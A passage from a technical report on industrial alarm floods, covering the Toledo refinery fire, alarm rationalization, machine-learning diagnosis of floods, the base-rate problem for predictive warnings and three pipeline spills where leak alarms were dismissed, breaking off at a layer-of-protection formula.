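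A target of no more than 1 percent of time in flood allows 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. A site could therefore have a seven-hour flood every month, all on one operator's shift, and still meet the target. The last two hours before the Toledo fire, when alarm rates reached up to 28 times the flood threshold, were less than 0.3 percent of a month. The measure also counts a 10-minute period with 11 alarms the same as one with 281. September 20 had about 16.5 hours in flood, enough to break the monthly target by itself, but managers would have seen this only in a report after the fire.

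ISA-18.2 tells sites to record the number of alarm floods and each flood's duration, alarm count and peak. It sets no targets for these measures, so a site can collect the numbers without having to act on them. In June 2024 CSB asked ISA to add such targets. It also asked the refinery's new operator, Ohio Refining Company, to stop relying on a monthly average. The company had rewritten its alarm philosophy a year earlier, and CSB found the same gap in the new version.

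Ohio Refining then added EEMUA's guidance on upsets. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company now measures floods daily as well as monthly and uses a tracker to log any console that exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes. The process control team must review and close each entry. CSB accepted these changes in December 2024. It also credited a clean-up with "significantly" improving the crude unit's console, but published no figures. ISA told CSB it would make the change and supplied a plan and timetable. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) rates that response as acceptable but leaves the recommendation open. Until ISA publishes the new edition, a site can follow ISA-18.2 and still judge its alarm performance by monthly figures.

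### How far an ordinary clean-up goes

Between 5:30 and 6:45 on the evening of the fire, Toledo's console received 765 alarms from 203 tags. The six busiest tags produced 47.2 percent of them. The CSB concludes that more use of deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha.

Its own counts suggest that removing repeats would have shrunk the flood without ending it, though the smaller flood might have left the crew enough attention to find the open valve. If each of the six busiest alarms had sounded only once, about 410 alarms would have remained, or 55 every 10 minutes. If all 203 tags had sounded exactly once, the operators would still have received 27 every 10 minutes, which is nearly three times the flood threshold and inside EEMUA's "hard to cope with" range.

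A thorough clean-up also removes alarms that should never have existed. The largest recent reduction claimed is at Petromidia, Romania's biggest refinery, where alarm floods were routine and some alarms stayed on permanently in normal operation. *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) describes a project with the automation company Emerson that brought alarm rates within EEMUA 191's recommendations. Emerson's software does not need to make predictions. It searches the alarm log for the most frequent alarms, alarms that never clear and recurring sequences. Refinery staff then checked proposed changes to limits, priorities and suppression against steady running, start-ups and disturbances. *Decision Support System for Improved Operations, Maintenance, and Safety* (Goel, 2020), a Texas A&M University dissertation, presents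 a similar tool that benchmarks an alarm log against performance measures and plots each day's alarms.

If Toledo had cut its alarms by 95 percent throughout the final 75 minutes, about 38 would have remained, or roughly five every 10 minutes. But Petromidia's figure comes from the seller and covers total alarm volume. A refinery with many chattering and permanently active alarms can remove most of its volume on quiet days and still have a bad flood when a compressor trips. A more useful figure would be the peak alarm rate in comparable upsets before and after the reduction.

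Alarm clean-up should come before machine learning. It is cheaper, an engineer can explain every change, and much of what a model learns from an untidy log will be which alarms chatter. Machine learning is more useful after the clean-up, when the remaining alarms are different ones with a single cause.

### Learning which alarms will repeat

Researchers measure chatter by run length, the time between consecutive soundings of the same alarm. A common chatter index is the sum of P(r)/r over all run lengths, where P(r) is the share of the alarm's runs that last r seconds. The index is roughly the number of repeats per second. An alarm that repeats every 20 seconds scores 0.05, a usual cut-off. Toledo's busiest alarm sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30, which gives a score of about 0.37.

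Sigma2's *Machine learning for predicting chattering alarms* (2021) describes how a research group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology used run lengths to forecast chatter. The group sorted past alarms by whether they were prone to chatter later, then trained a neural network to tell the two kinds apart. Such forecasts could help engineers find alarms that need a deadband before those alarms chatter in the next upset.

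Tamascelli and colleagues studied a problem closer to the operator's. Acknowledging an alarm silences it, but the trouble may come back. In 26,473 records from the ammonia plant, they marked each acknowledgement that was followed within 30 minutes by another alarm from the same instrument, and found only 119. They trained a model, which combines a linear formula with a neural network, on two thirds of the records and tested it on the rest, which included 41 of the marked cases.

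The model was 99.5 percent accurate, but a program that never gave a warning would have done as well, because only 41 of the 8,824 records called for one. The model found two of the 41, and half of its warnings were correct. The researchers therefore lowered the probability needed for a warning from 0.5 to 0.012. Recall, the share of the 41 that the model found, rose to 90 percent. Precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, fell to 34 percent, with about 110 warnings in total.

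That is a light load for an operator and a promising result, but the researchers chose the new threshold by looking at the test records, so it would probably do less well on new records. Most of the log also comes from the period of one power outage, and the next upset may have nothing to do with power.

### Matching a new flood to old ones

Grouping methods identify alarms that often occur together. *Fault Diagnosis using Deep Neural Networks for Industrial Alarm Sequence Clustering* (2024) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, here alarm data, into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. A second network places similar sets of numbers near one another on a map, and a clustering algorithm finds the groups. The groups are unlabelled, so an engineer has to work out what each one means, including whether it reflects a fault or only a routine operation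 such as a start-up.

Where a site has records of past floods and their causes, it can search them for one that resembles the present flood. The order of the alarms carries useful information, because a fault reaches nearby equipment before distant equipment, but two floods with the same cause never match exactly. Sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare strands of DNA, allows for the differences. It awards points for matching alarms and deducts points for mismatches and gaps. The best score for a stretch that ends at alarm i of one flood and alarm j of the other is

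H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g }

where s is the score for pairing the two alarms and g is the penalty for a gap. The zero lets the comparison start afresh anywhere, so the method finds the most similar stretch even if the two floods began differently.

Suppose a match adds 2 points and a mismatch or a gap subtracts 1. A past flood consisted of alarms A, B, C, D, E, in that order, and the new one has so far produced A, C, X, D. The best alignment pairs A with A, skips B, pairs C with C, skips X and pairs D with D, for 2 − 1 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 4 points. Four perfect matches would have scored 8. The software repeats this for every stored flood and shows the operator the closest one, along with its cause and the crew's response.

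Toledo would have been a suitable case for this method. The 2019 upset began with a loss of steam, unlike the one in 2022, but an alignment that matched the part of the alarm sequence they shared could have retrieved the 2019 incident and the valve that ended it. Someone would have had to store the 2019 flood with the correct cause.

Time stamps can put alarms in the wrong order. Some systems record when an alarm reached the control room instead of when it occurred, and a later event can arrive first over a pipeline's slow telecommunications links. *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (2021) handles uncertainty by treating the fault as a hidden state that produces alarms with certain probabilities, and inferring the state from the alarms that appear.

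Operators need to identify the fault behind an alarm flood while the flood is still going on. *Enhanced clustering and classification of alarm floods based on an information-theoretic approach* (2024), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, first clusters past floods into a database and then trains a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to recognize a new flood early. Tamascelli has applied word2vec, a method that learns which words tend to appear near each other in text, to alarms. An ensemble of these models learns which alarms occur together under different faults. As a new flood unfolds, the models predict which alarms should surround the ones already seen. Models score higher when they predict correctly, and the scores indicate the most probable fault.

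Without a safeguard, all of these methods will label a new fault as the nearest known one. *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods* adds a check for this. The method runs many small filters over the alarm records to extract patterns in time, then uses a set of simple linear classifiers to pick the most likely known type of flood. Finally, it estimates how far the new flood lies from others of that type and can label it unfamiliar. The method uses more data as the flood continues, so an early classification can change. On a public simulated dataset, it beat four published methods and two simple baselines at the combined task of classifying known floods and detecting new ones.

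An early diagnosis is less reliable because different faults often begin with the same few alarms. A site has to set a confidence threshold for displaying a cause. During a flood, showing a wrong cause may be worse than showing none, since it sends people to the wrong valve.

### Predicting the next alarm and finding the cause

Software can also forecast which alarm will come next. *APT* (Strem, Dhami and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the Technical University of Darmstadt and the automation company ABB, presents a transformer that combines different kinds of plant data to make this forecast. A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models. Adding sensor readings to the alarm log helps because a reading may already be moving towards its limit before any alarm has been logged.

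A model can predict the next alarm accurately without being useful. In the last 75 minutes at Toledo, six tags produced nearly half of all alarms, so a program that always guessed one of those six would often have been right. Researchers should remove chattering alarms before they score a model. The forecast also has to name something the operator can still prevent, or it only adds to what the operator has to read.

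Causal methods aim at the alarm that started the others. One approach uses transfer entropy, which measures how much the recent state of alarm X helps to predict alarm Y beyond what Y's own recent state already gives:

T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) · log [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

Here x and y are the present states of the two alarms and y′ is the next state of Y. If X does not help predict y′, the ratio is 1, so its logarithm and T are both zero. Software calculates T for every pair of alarms, keeps the strong links and draws a map that leads back to the first alarm. Another approach, the Hawkes process, models each alarm as temporarily raising the chance of certain others and estimates by how much.

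Both can show a false link between two alarms when their shared cause has no alarm. If a voltage dip stops a small pump immediately and a large compressor a minute later, the pump's alarm predicts the compressor's, and the map shows an arrow between two machines that have no effect on each other. Piping diagrams can rule out such arrows, much as Chevron's knowledge graph rules out unrelated operator actions. At Toledo, such a diagram would have needed to include the bypass line.

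Language models are the newest addition, and they are mostly used to explain what other tools have found. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) detects a fault with principal component analysis, picks out the readings that contribute most to it and has a language model write the explanation. If it picks the wrong readings, the explanation will be fluent but wrong. *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a language model that calls on and coordinates specialized diagnostic tools, so that operators no longer have to interpret raw numbers.

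Vendors already market language models for handling alarm floods. Emerson's *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* (2026) offers one that runs on the plant's own computers, turns floods into prioritized summaries that highlight root causes, and identifies nuisance alarms for engineers to review.

### Simulated floods and real plants

Most of these results come from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulation whose data are tidier than a real plant's. Researchers can switch on each fault at a known moment, so they know the cause of every flood. At Toledo, by contrast, 203 tags set off alarms on one console in 75 minutes, while several things were wrong at once and many controllers were in manual.

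Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely created the same kinds of disturbance in both, modelled on what an attacker might do, and allowed each detector false alarms on only 0.1 percent of normal readings. On the simulator, at the second of four levels of severity, the classical statistical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances, and neural networks caught at least 89 percent of the instances of two. Detection fell on the real facility, by amounts that varied by detector and disturbance, and the neural networks performed worst.

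The disturbances were deliberate and the task was detection, so the results do not apply to sorting alarm floods. A refinery would learn more from testing the methods on its own recorded floods, even if it had only a dozen.

### When the filter hides the alarm that matters

In the 75 minutes before the Toledo refinery fire, the most frequent alarm was "High Flow from Coker Gas Plant to Fuel Gas Mix Drum". The coker gas plant is the gas-treating plant that the crew had bypassed. The flow meter normally measured gas, but that evening naphtha was flowing through it. The operators needed to know where the liquid in the drum was coming from, and the source was in the alarm's name. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on the alarm.

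This alarm had the usual signs of a nuisance, since it chattered and concerned equipment that was out of normal service. A filter that combined repeats into one line with a counter would have shortened the list and kept the name of the source on it, but a filter that removed the alarm entirely would have removed the best clue on the screen. State-based rules carry the same risk, since a rule that muted alarms from a bypassed plant would have muted the washing tower's level alarms while the tower filled.

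People make this mistake too, as when the board operator shelved those level alarms at 6:06, three minutes before naphtha reached the mix drum. At 6:14 the tower set off a different alarm, for a high pressure difference between its top and bottom, but by then the operators had many others to read. An imperfect filter can therefore be worth having, but it must hide fewer important alarms than an overwhelmed person would miss, and none that the person would have caught.

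The strongest defence is a list of alarms that no software may hide. ISA-18.2 lets a site forbid shelving for safety alarms. Toledo barred operators from shelving some alarms and set a 12-hour limit on the rest. But it allowed the tower's level alarms to disappear, even though its hazard analysis relied on alarms to protect against the tower overflowing. Any alarm that a hazard analysis names as a safeguard should be on the list. This rule would not have protected the flow alarm, because the reviewers of the bypass valve had dismissed backflow as a concern and so had little reason to protect an alarm that revealed it. Folding or reordering the other alarms is safer than deleting them, and operators should always be able to open the full alarm list with one click.

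Ohio Refining's 2023 philosophy allows software to suppress a group of alarms after a known event, such as a compressor trip, if the alarms are no longer meaningful to the operator and hiding them cannot create a hazard. Engineers define the groups beforehand, so they can debate each one before an upset. They cannot do this if a trained model chooses which alarms to suppress during the upset. A cautious site can use the model to propose groups and have engineers turn the good ones into fixed rules. If a site does use a model to filter alarms live, the filter should stop when a flood does not resemble those in its training data, and the screen should show that it has stopped.

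Every suppression also needs a record of the time, the alarm, the reading, and the rule or model version responsible. The CSB could tell that the tower alarms were shelved at 6:06 because the control system had logged it. If a learned filter suppresses alarms, engineers can use the same kind of log to check each week which ones operators did not see.

The most direct test is to replay past floods through the filter, list every alarm it would have hidden and ask experienced operators whether any of those alarms would have led them to the cause. Passing this test does not prove that the filter is safe, because a filter that hides a decisive alarm in one flood out of seven still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 20 replays without a mistake. Start-ups supply plenty of floods to replay (Toledo's console spent about 13 percent of July 2022 in flood), but fatal accidents happen during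 other kinds of flood.

A replay also depends on what the plant recorded. Toledo's mix drum had two level meters. The one that followed the naphtha correctly had stopped sending readings to the data historian in August 2021, though the control room could still see them, and nobody restored the connection until after the fire. A replay of that evening from the historian's readings would have included only the other meter, which stuck at 67 percent.

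## False alerts, missed warnings and disbelieved leak alarms

A prediction model adds messages to the console, unlike filters and clean-ups, which remove them. Most of the new alerts can be false even if the model is good at telling trouble from normal running, because serious trouble is rare and the model checks for it all day. Operators who have seen mostly false alerts have good reason to doubt the next one.

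### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

Suppose a refinery unit has a certain kind of upset once every 20 days. A model checks the readings every ten minutes and catches 85 percent of the upsets. It gives a false alert on 1 percent of the checks made when no upset is coming.

In 20 days the model makes 2,880 checks. To keep the sum simple, let one of them fall just before the upset. The other 2,879 produce about 29 false alerts, or 1.4 a day. Because the model misses some upsets, a true alert comes only once in about 23 days, and about 34 false ones arrive in the meantime. Precision is therefore just under 3 percent. In general,

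precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

where r is recall, f is the share of quiet checks that give a false alert, and π is the base rate, the share of checks that come just before an event. Here π is 1 in 2,880. With a base rate that small, better recall hardly helps. A model that caught every upset would still have a precision of only 3.4 percent. The false-alert rate has to fall a long way, and precision reaches 50 percent only when it is near 0.03 percent per check.

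| Quiet checks that give a false alert | False alerts a year, one model | Precision | False alerts per 12-hour shift, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 526 | 2.9% | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 53 | 23% | 0.7 |
| 0.03% | 16 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 0.003% | 1.6 | 91% | 0.02 |

The last column shows the effect of adding nine similar models, each for a different upset. At the 1 percent rate, the board operator gets about seven false alerts a shift and a true one about every fifth shift. Seven more messages would barely change the usual alarm statistics, since the Toledo console received about 58 alarms per 12 hours even in January 2022, a quiet month. A site could therefore meet every alarm-rate target while its operators learn that the adviser's alerts are nearly always false.

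The table overstates the model's performance by holding recall at 85 percent even as the threshold rises. If recall fell to 60 percent, the model would miss about seven of the 18 upsets a year instead of three, and precision at the 0.03 percent rate would be about 41 percent.

False alerts also bunch together. Two checks ten minutes apart use nearly the same readings, so one cold night may produce a dozen false alerts and the following week none. Operators therefore face fewer separate interruptions than the average suggests. But the bunches tend to come during start-ups, shutdowns and bad weather, when real upsets are also more likely, so operators can learn to ignore the model at the wrong times.

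A second source of evidence can raise precision much faster than a stricter threshold. In the example, an alert multiplies the odds of an upset by r/f, which is 85. The odds start at 1 to 2,879, so one alert raises the probability to about 3 percent. A matching alert from a separate source with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 85 again, raising the probability to about 71 percent. This works only if the two sources err independently. A second alert from the same model, reading the same faulty meter, adds almost no evidence. Waiting for confirmation also uses up lead time, and a site that requires both alerts will miss more upsets than it would with either source alone.

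### A computed warning with a long record

Pipeline operators have worked with computed warnings of rare events for decades. Leak detection software compares the oil going in with the oil coming out and corrects for changes in pressure and temperature, which alter how much oil the pipe holds. If the imbalance passes a limit, an alarm sounds, and a person usually decides whether to stop the pumps.

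The software in the cases below used physics and statistics instead of machine learning, but its controllers were in the same position as operators with a machine learning adviser. Real leaks are rare, but harmless imbalances are common because every pump start, pump stop or lost signal disturbs the calculations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, has examined three large spills in which controllers had evidence of a leak in front of them and kept pumping or started again.

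### Main Pass, 2023: an imbalance and no alarm

The Main Pass Oil Gathering system collects crude from producers off Louisiana. On November 15, 2023, seabed movement broke the seal of a fitting on its 18-inch underwater line, and about 1.1 million gallons escaped. NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* puts the start of the leak at about 7:00 p.m.

The Associated Press reported that the controller noticed pressure changes about 45 minutes into a shift that began at 6:00. Less oil was leaving the line than entering it, and around 12:30 a.m. the outflow fell to zero. The controller said his supervisor had recommended against a shutdown as the pressure dropped. Even at zero outflow, he and his colleagues attributed the data to faulty equipment. The day shift noticed the trend and began shutting down the line around 6:30 a.m., six hours after the outflow had stopped.

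A failed flow meter would have explained the zero flow reading but not the falling pressure. A fault in the data system might have explained both. The NTSB found that the controller was unsure whether the data were accurate, and that the system "indicated but did not alert" him to a leak. With no alarm, he had to notice the pattern, trust it and decide to stop the line.

Published durations for the spill differ. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline regulator, dates the first indication to around 7:30 p.m. in its notice to the company. PHMSA (2026) puts the release at more than nine hours. The NTSB says the data indicated a leak for more than 11 hours without alerting anyone. The clock times fit the NTSB's figure better, since 7:00 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. is eleven and a half hours, though PHMSA's figure is compatible as a minimum. The Associated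 Press gives "nearly 13 hours" before shutdown, which matches neither the start of the shutdown nor its completion at about 9:00 a.m., some 14 hours after the leak began.

In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced a proposed civil penalty of $9,622,054 against Panther Operating Company, the affiliate of Third Coast that ran the line. It is the largest the government has ever proposed in a pipeline safety case. Besides the events in the control room that night, it covers PHMSA's allegation that the company failed to reassess the line when new risks appeared. Funk (2026), in *Record $9.6 million fine for Third Coast after substantial oil spill*, reported that the company considered some of the allegations inaccurate and planned to take them up with the agency. The head of the Pipeline Safety Trust, a watchdog group, said the penalty was less than 3 percent of the company's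 estimated annual earnings.

Third Coast has since added a leak alarm, with a tolerance based on historical flow patterns, and is installing leak detection software. With an alarm, its controllers would not have had to spot the trend unaided, but the controllers at San Pedro Bay had one and it was not enough.

### San Pedro Bay, 2021: eight alarms

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline carries crude 17 miles from Platform Elly, off southern California, to a pump station in Long Beach. In January 2021 two container ships dragged their anchors onto it in a storm, and nobody told Beta Offshore, the pipeline's operator. Cracks grew in the damaged section until it leaked on October 1. NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) describes the next 14 hours almost minute by minute.

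That afternoon a tank that separates water from the oil had malfunctioned, and the water content of the mixture in the pipeline had risen from the usual 0.5 percent to about 50 percent. The crew fixed the tank at about 4:00 p.m., and the leak alarm sounded at 4:10. The two controllers on the platform blamed the alarm on the water. The control room had also received repeated alarms for lost communication with the shore, including six within two hours. The day controller took the leak alarm for another communication problem and told investigators that "it happens to us all the time".

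They left a pump running for an hour, stopped it to let the line settle, and started it again. Over the night they and their colleagues restarted the line seven times:

| Pump restarted | Next leak alarm | Minutes between |
|---|---|---|
| 5:40 p.m. | 5:52 p.m. | 12 |
| 7:03 p.m. | 7:15 p.m. | 12 |
| 8:29 p.m. | 8:39 p.m. | 10 |
| 9:12 p.m. | 9:23 p.m. | 11 |
| 9:44 p.m. | 10:01 p.m. | 17 |
| 11:15 p.m. | 11:30 p.m. | 15 |
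| 5:11 a.m. | 5:28 a.m. | 17 |

Momentary signal losses would be unlikely to produce a pattern this regular, and the NTSB found no correlation between the communication alarms and the leak alarms. A leak could produce it, but watery oil or a bad meter might also have tripped the same limit each time the oil began to move.

The crew looked for other evidence, but most of their checks could hardly have found the leak. The software placed it at "Mile 0", the platform. A field operator inspected the pumps, meters and pipe there and found nothing, which seemed to confirm that the alarm was false. The real leak was miles away on the sea floor. The line had only two pressure meters, one at each end, and according to the company's own spill plan, location errors grow as leaks get smaller. The alarm returned after the pipeline superintendent rebooted the leak detection system, and again after the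 night controller switched to the other flow meter.

From about 12:20 to 2:20 a.m. they compared the meter readings at both ends by hand and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were missing. This ruled out an error in the software's arithmetic, and the earlier change of meter had already made a faulty platform meter less likely. The controller stopped the pump, and the company sent a boat along the route. The crew searched in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights and reported at 5:10 that they had found nothing. The controller restarted the pump one minute later. The search would probably have missed the oil even if it were there, so it should barely have changed anyone's estimate of the chance of a leak, but it outweighed seven alarms and a measured loss. After the eighth alarm the day controller stopped the line for good at 6:04, and a second search, in daylight, found an oil sheen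 about a mile and a half long.

Beta's written procedure, in bold red letters, was to shut the pipeline down if controllers suspected a leak or the system indicated one. PHMSA estimated that about 34 barrels had escaped by five minutes after the first alarm; the final total was 588. NTSB (2023) put the damage at about $160 million and named frequent earlier communication alarms as one reason for the controllers' response.

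### Marshall, 2010: alarms with an expert to explain them

On July 25, 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B, a 30-inch crude pipeline, ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of a planned shutdown. According to NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the controller in Edmonton, Canada, received several pressure alarms within five minutes, and the most severe kind of leak alarm from the company's Material Balance System. This software used a hydraulic model to calculate the flow and pressure in each section and compared them with measured values.

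An Enbridge analyst on each shift ran the software and helped controllers interpret these alarms. The analyst that evening concluded that the line had column separation, a bubble of vapor that forms where the pressure is too low to keep the oil liquid. Within minutes the alarm cleared by itself, as it usually did once a shutdown had stopped the flow, but the controllers took this as a sign that nothing serious was wrong.

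The night shift started pumping at 4:04 a.m. The controller had not heard about the evening's alarms. The leak alarm came back within eight minutes, and a different analyst also blamed column separation. He then realised that his software was not set up for the valves the company had closed at one station, which gave everyone another reason to doubt it. The controller told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". By about 5:00, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since pumping started. The shift lead ordered a shutdown.

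At 6:35 the shift lead, the analyst and an on-call supervisor discussed the problem. The analyst called the alarms "false," saying column separation made the software unreliable, and the supervisor approved another attempt. They pumped for another half hour. At 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture, a gas utility worker phoned to report oil in a creek. The two restarts had sent about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81 percent of the spill.

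The analyst dismissed the leak alarm because the software showed column separation, but a large leak also empties part of the pipe, and the software shows that void as column separation too. Staff could have used other evidence to tell a leak from ordinary column separation. Column separation usually forms at high ground, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Pressure beyond the station also stayed at a few pounds per square inch however hard the controller pumped. Nobody began by checking the elevation profile or the alarm history.

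Line 6B's alarm history would have helped the staff. Column separation routinely caused leak alarms across the control center. Analysts took between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per shift in 2010, and one analyst said that column separation caused three in five of them. On Line 6B, however, the control center had attributed only three leak alarms to column separation in the year before the rupture, none of them near Marshall. The staff applied the control center's overall base rate to a line and a location where it did not hold.

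### How a true warning gets explained away

The NTSB called it natural for Enbridge's staff to assume that column separation had caused the alarms, and judging by frequency alone, they would have been right nearly every time. Few of the controllers and shift leads involved had ever seen a rupture, so their experience of leak alarms favoured that explanation. At San Pedro Bay the controllers had no formal training in the leak detection system, and the company could not show that it had practised an emergency shutdown of the line in the previous five years.

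False leak alarms do not explain all of this. They fit Marshall best. At San Pedro Bay both controllers had a background of false signals, but the day controller blamed communication alarms, which had a different cause. At Main Pass no leak alarm sounded that night, and the problem was general doubt about the data. Accident reports also describe true alarms that people dismissed, but say little about how often controllers stopped a line promptly or rightly ignored a false alarm. Three spills cannot show how much disbelief each false alarm adds.

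The Marshall and San Pedro Bay spills show how easily staff can find an innocent explanation for a leak alarm. Events that disturb a pipeline tend to disturb its instruments and software too, so staff can blame the alarm on the disturbance. At Marshall they blamed the shutdown, and at San Pedro Bay the water. A lack of outside reports can then seem to confirm the explanation. An Enbridge regional manager argued at 10:16 a.m. that a rupture was unlikely because "we haven't had any phone calls". Residents had been calling 911 about the smell since 9:25 the night before, but nobody passed the calls on to Enbridge. At San Pedro Bay a ship reported an oil slick to the Coast Guard at 6:30 p.m., and that report did not reach Beta either.

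Stopping also costs money, because a producer whose export line is shut has to store its oil or cut production. There is little evidence that this swayed anyone. The NTSB's probable causes for Main Pass and San Pedro Bay do not mention commercial pressure, and Enbridge's controllers had authority to stop a line without fear of reprisal. But Enbridge's procedures did make it easier to restart a line when the analyst reported an alarm as "false", since only a "valid" alarm required a supervisor or regional manager to approve the restart.

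### Setting the threshold by the price of each error

A site can choose its threshold by comparing what the two mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a warning is true, M the cost of ignoring a true warning, and F the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless pipeline shutdown costs $300,000 and that ignoring a real leak costs $30 million more than stopping promptly. A shutdown is then justified whenever the probability of a leak is above about 1 percent, so even an alarm that is real only 3 percent of the time would justify one. Even if the controllers were right that the alarm was probably false, that would have been a bad reason to keep pumping.

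The formula treats each warning separately, so it overrates bad models. On a pipeline, the model from the first example would recommend 1.4 needless shutdowns a day, and the crew would soon stop obeying it. F therefore has to include how much each false alarm reduces the crew's trust in later warnings, and nobody has a good estimate of that. It also has to include the hazards of stopping and starting. Line 6B broke during a routine shutdown, less than a minute after the controller raised the pressure upstream of a valve. In a refinery, a needless trip may send large amounts of gas to the flare and lead to a start-up, which has its own risks.

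It often makes sense to set different thresholds for different responses. A weak warning can justify calling the field or checking another instrument, while a stronger one can justify a shutdown. The check should be likely to find the problem if there is one. Searching for a leak by boat meets that standard in daylight, but not in the dark with flashlights.

### Reasons and confidence figures

The 2007 edition of *Computational Pipeline Monitoring for Liquids*, the American Petroleum Institute's guidance on leak detection, called it desirable for software to give the cause of an alarm, or the probability of each cause. A machine learning adviser could do this. But at Marshall a specialist gave a cause, and the controllers, the shift lead and the supervisor all stopped looking for another. Software that displays only the most likely cause could have the same effect, and would favour column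 separation because that is the most common label in the records.

A more useful message would list the possible causes alongside the readings that distinguish them. For Line 6B, it might have listed "rupture" and "column separation", followed by the flat terrain, the missing oil and the lack of pressure beyond the station. The message should also show how precise its details are. On a line with two pressure meters, "Mile 0" was a rough estimate displayed as a location, and it led people to search the wrong place. The suggested action has to come first, because an operator in an alarm flood may not have time to read the longer message.

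A confidence figure is meaningful only if it is calibrated, so that about 30 percent of the warnings marked "30 percent" turn out to be true. Engineers can check this for steam dips, which happen often enough, but a company sees a rupture only once in many years, so for ruptures they have to use simulated leaks. Even a calibrated figure is of little use unless the site has decided how to respond to it. The San Pedro Bay software displayed values called lambdas, which rose as a leak became more likely. The controllers watched them rise during the first hour and responded by letting the line settle.

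Controllers should also know when the leak detection software is unreliable. At Marshall, the staff treated its unreliability as a reason to dismiss the alarm. If the software can miss leaks during column separation, then column separation is also a reason not to pump, because the line is running without one of its safeguards.

### Shutting down on an unexplained leak signal

In 1991, Enbridge's Edmonton staff blamed alarms on column separation and instrument error and pumped for more than an hour into a ruptured line at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, spilling 1.7 million gallons. The company then required controllers to shut down any line whose abnormal readings they could not explain within ten minutes. Despite this rule, people in the same control center made the same mistake on Line 6B in 2010. One controller told the NTSB that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. On the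 night of the Line 6B spill, the shift lead relied on a draft procedure that started the ten-minute clock only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe.

The word "unexplained" was also a weakness, because the staff always had an explanation. A stricter rule would require a shutdown unless someone has evidence that rules out a leak. Neither column separation at Marshall nor the platform inspection at San Pedro Bay would meet that standard. A restart should need approval from someone who did not make the original diagnosis and who can see the measured volumes. At Marshall, the supervisor who approved the second restart relied on the analyst who had proposed it.

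The main drawback of such a rule is that it makes every false alarm expensive, which is probably why it eroded. A company that keeps the rule has to buy better meters, more pressure sensors and software that works during start-ups, or its controllers will find ways around it. The NTSB asked Enbridge to make leak detection accurate during shutdowns, start-ups and column separation, and to train control center staff as teams. Federal control room rules also require controller training, but a crew that has never rehearsed stopping a line on doubtful evidence will probably find it hard to do at night when a supervisor advises against it.

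The rule needs care when applied to refineries. Stopping the pumps usually makes a pipeline safer, but shutting down a whole refinery unit may create new dangers. The default action in a refinery should be narrower, such as closing the feed to a vessel that seems to be overfilling, and the process hazard analysis team should choose it in advance.

### Alarm or alert

Before a machine learning message reaches the console, the site has to decide whether it is an alarm, which requires a response, or only an alert. This choice depends on more than the model's precision. A model whose warnings are right 3 percent of the time could still raise an alarm for a major leak if its false alarms were rare enough for controllers to act on each one. If a model predicts that a heater will need cleaning next week, it should produce an alert even if such predictions are right 80 percent of the time, because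 nothing has to be done on this shift. Machine learning messages should also pass the same rationalization review as any other alarm.

An alert can go unnoticed. The imbalance at Main Pass was effectively an alert that nobody was responsible for. Every alert therefore needs a named person, often a day-shift engineer instead of the board operator, who must read it by a set time. It also needs a condition that promotes it to an alarm, such as a second instrument showing the same trend or an imbalance that persists for half an hour. Third Coast's new leak alarm does this for one signal. Promotion adds another alarm that can itself be false, so engineers should test the promotion rule on past data first.

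Classing every model warning as an alert keeps the alarm count low but hides urgent warnings on a list. If a team instead makes every warning an alarm because it wants operators to use the model, the result is the seven false calls a shift in the invented example. A model with little record at the site can start by sending alerts to engineers, who log whether each one was right. If operators later come to trust the model, the site needs to watch for over-trust.

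A message that requires action should stay on the screen until somebody records its cause. The leak alarm at Marshall disappeared when the flow stopped, and a model's warning will also disappear when its score drops below the threshold, whether or not the danger has passed. If the Marshall alarm had stayed up with "column separation, unconfirmed" beside it, the night shift would have seen it before starting the pumps.

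## How much protection an adviser can be credited with

Once a site has decided which of a model's messages are alarms, its hazard analysis team has to put a number on how much protection those alarms provide. That number affects whether the company buys another automatic shutdown system. A team that gives the adviser too much credit may leave out equipment that would have stopped an accident.

### Multiplying the layers

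Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is the usual way to get that number. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry group, published the standard text on the method in 2001. A team takes one accident scenario from the process hazard analysis and estimates how often the initiating event, the fault that starts it, occurs. It then multiplies by the probability of failure on demand of each independent protection layer, which is the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it:

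accident frequency = F × P₁ × P₂ × ... × Pₙ

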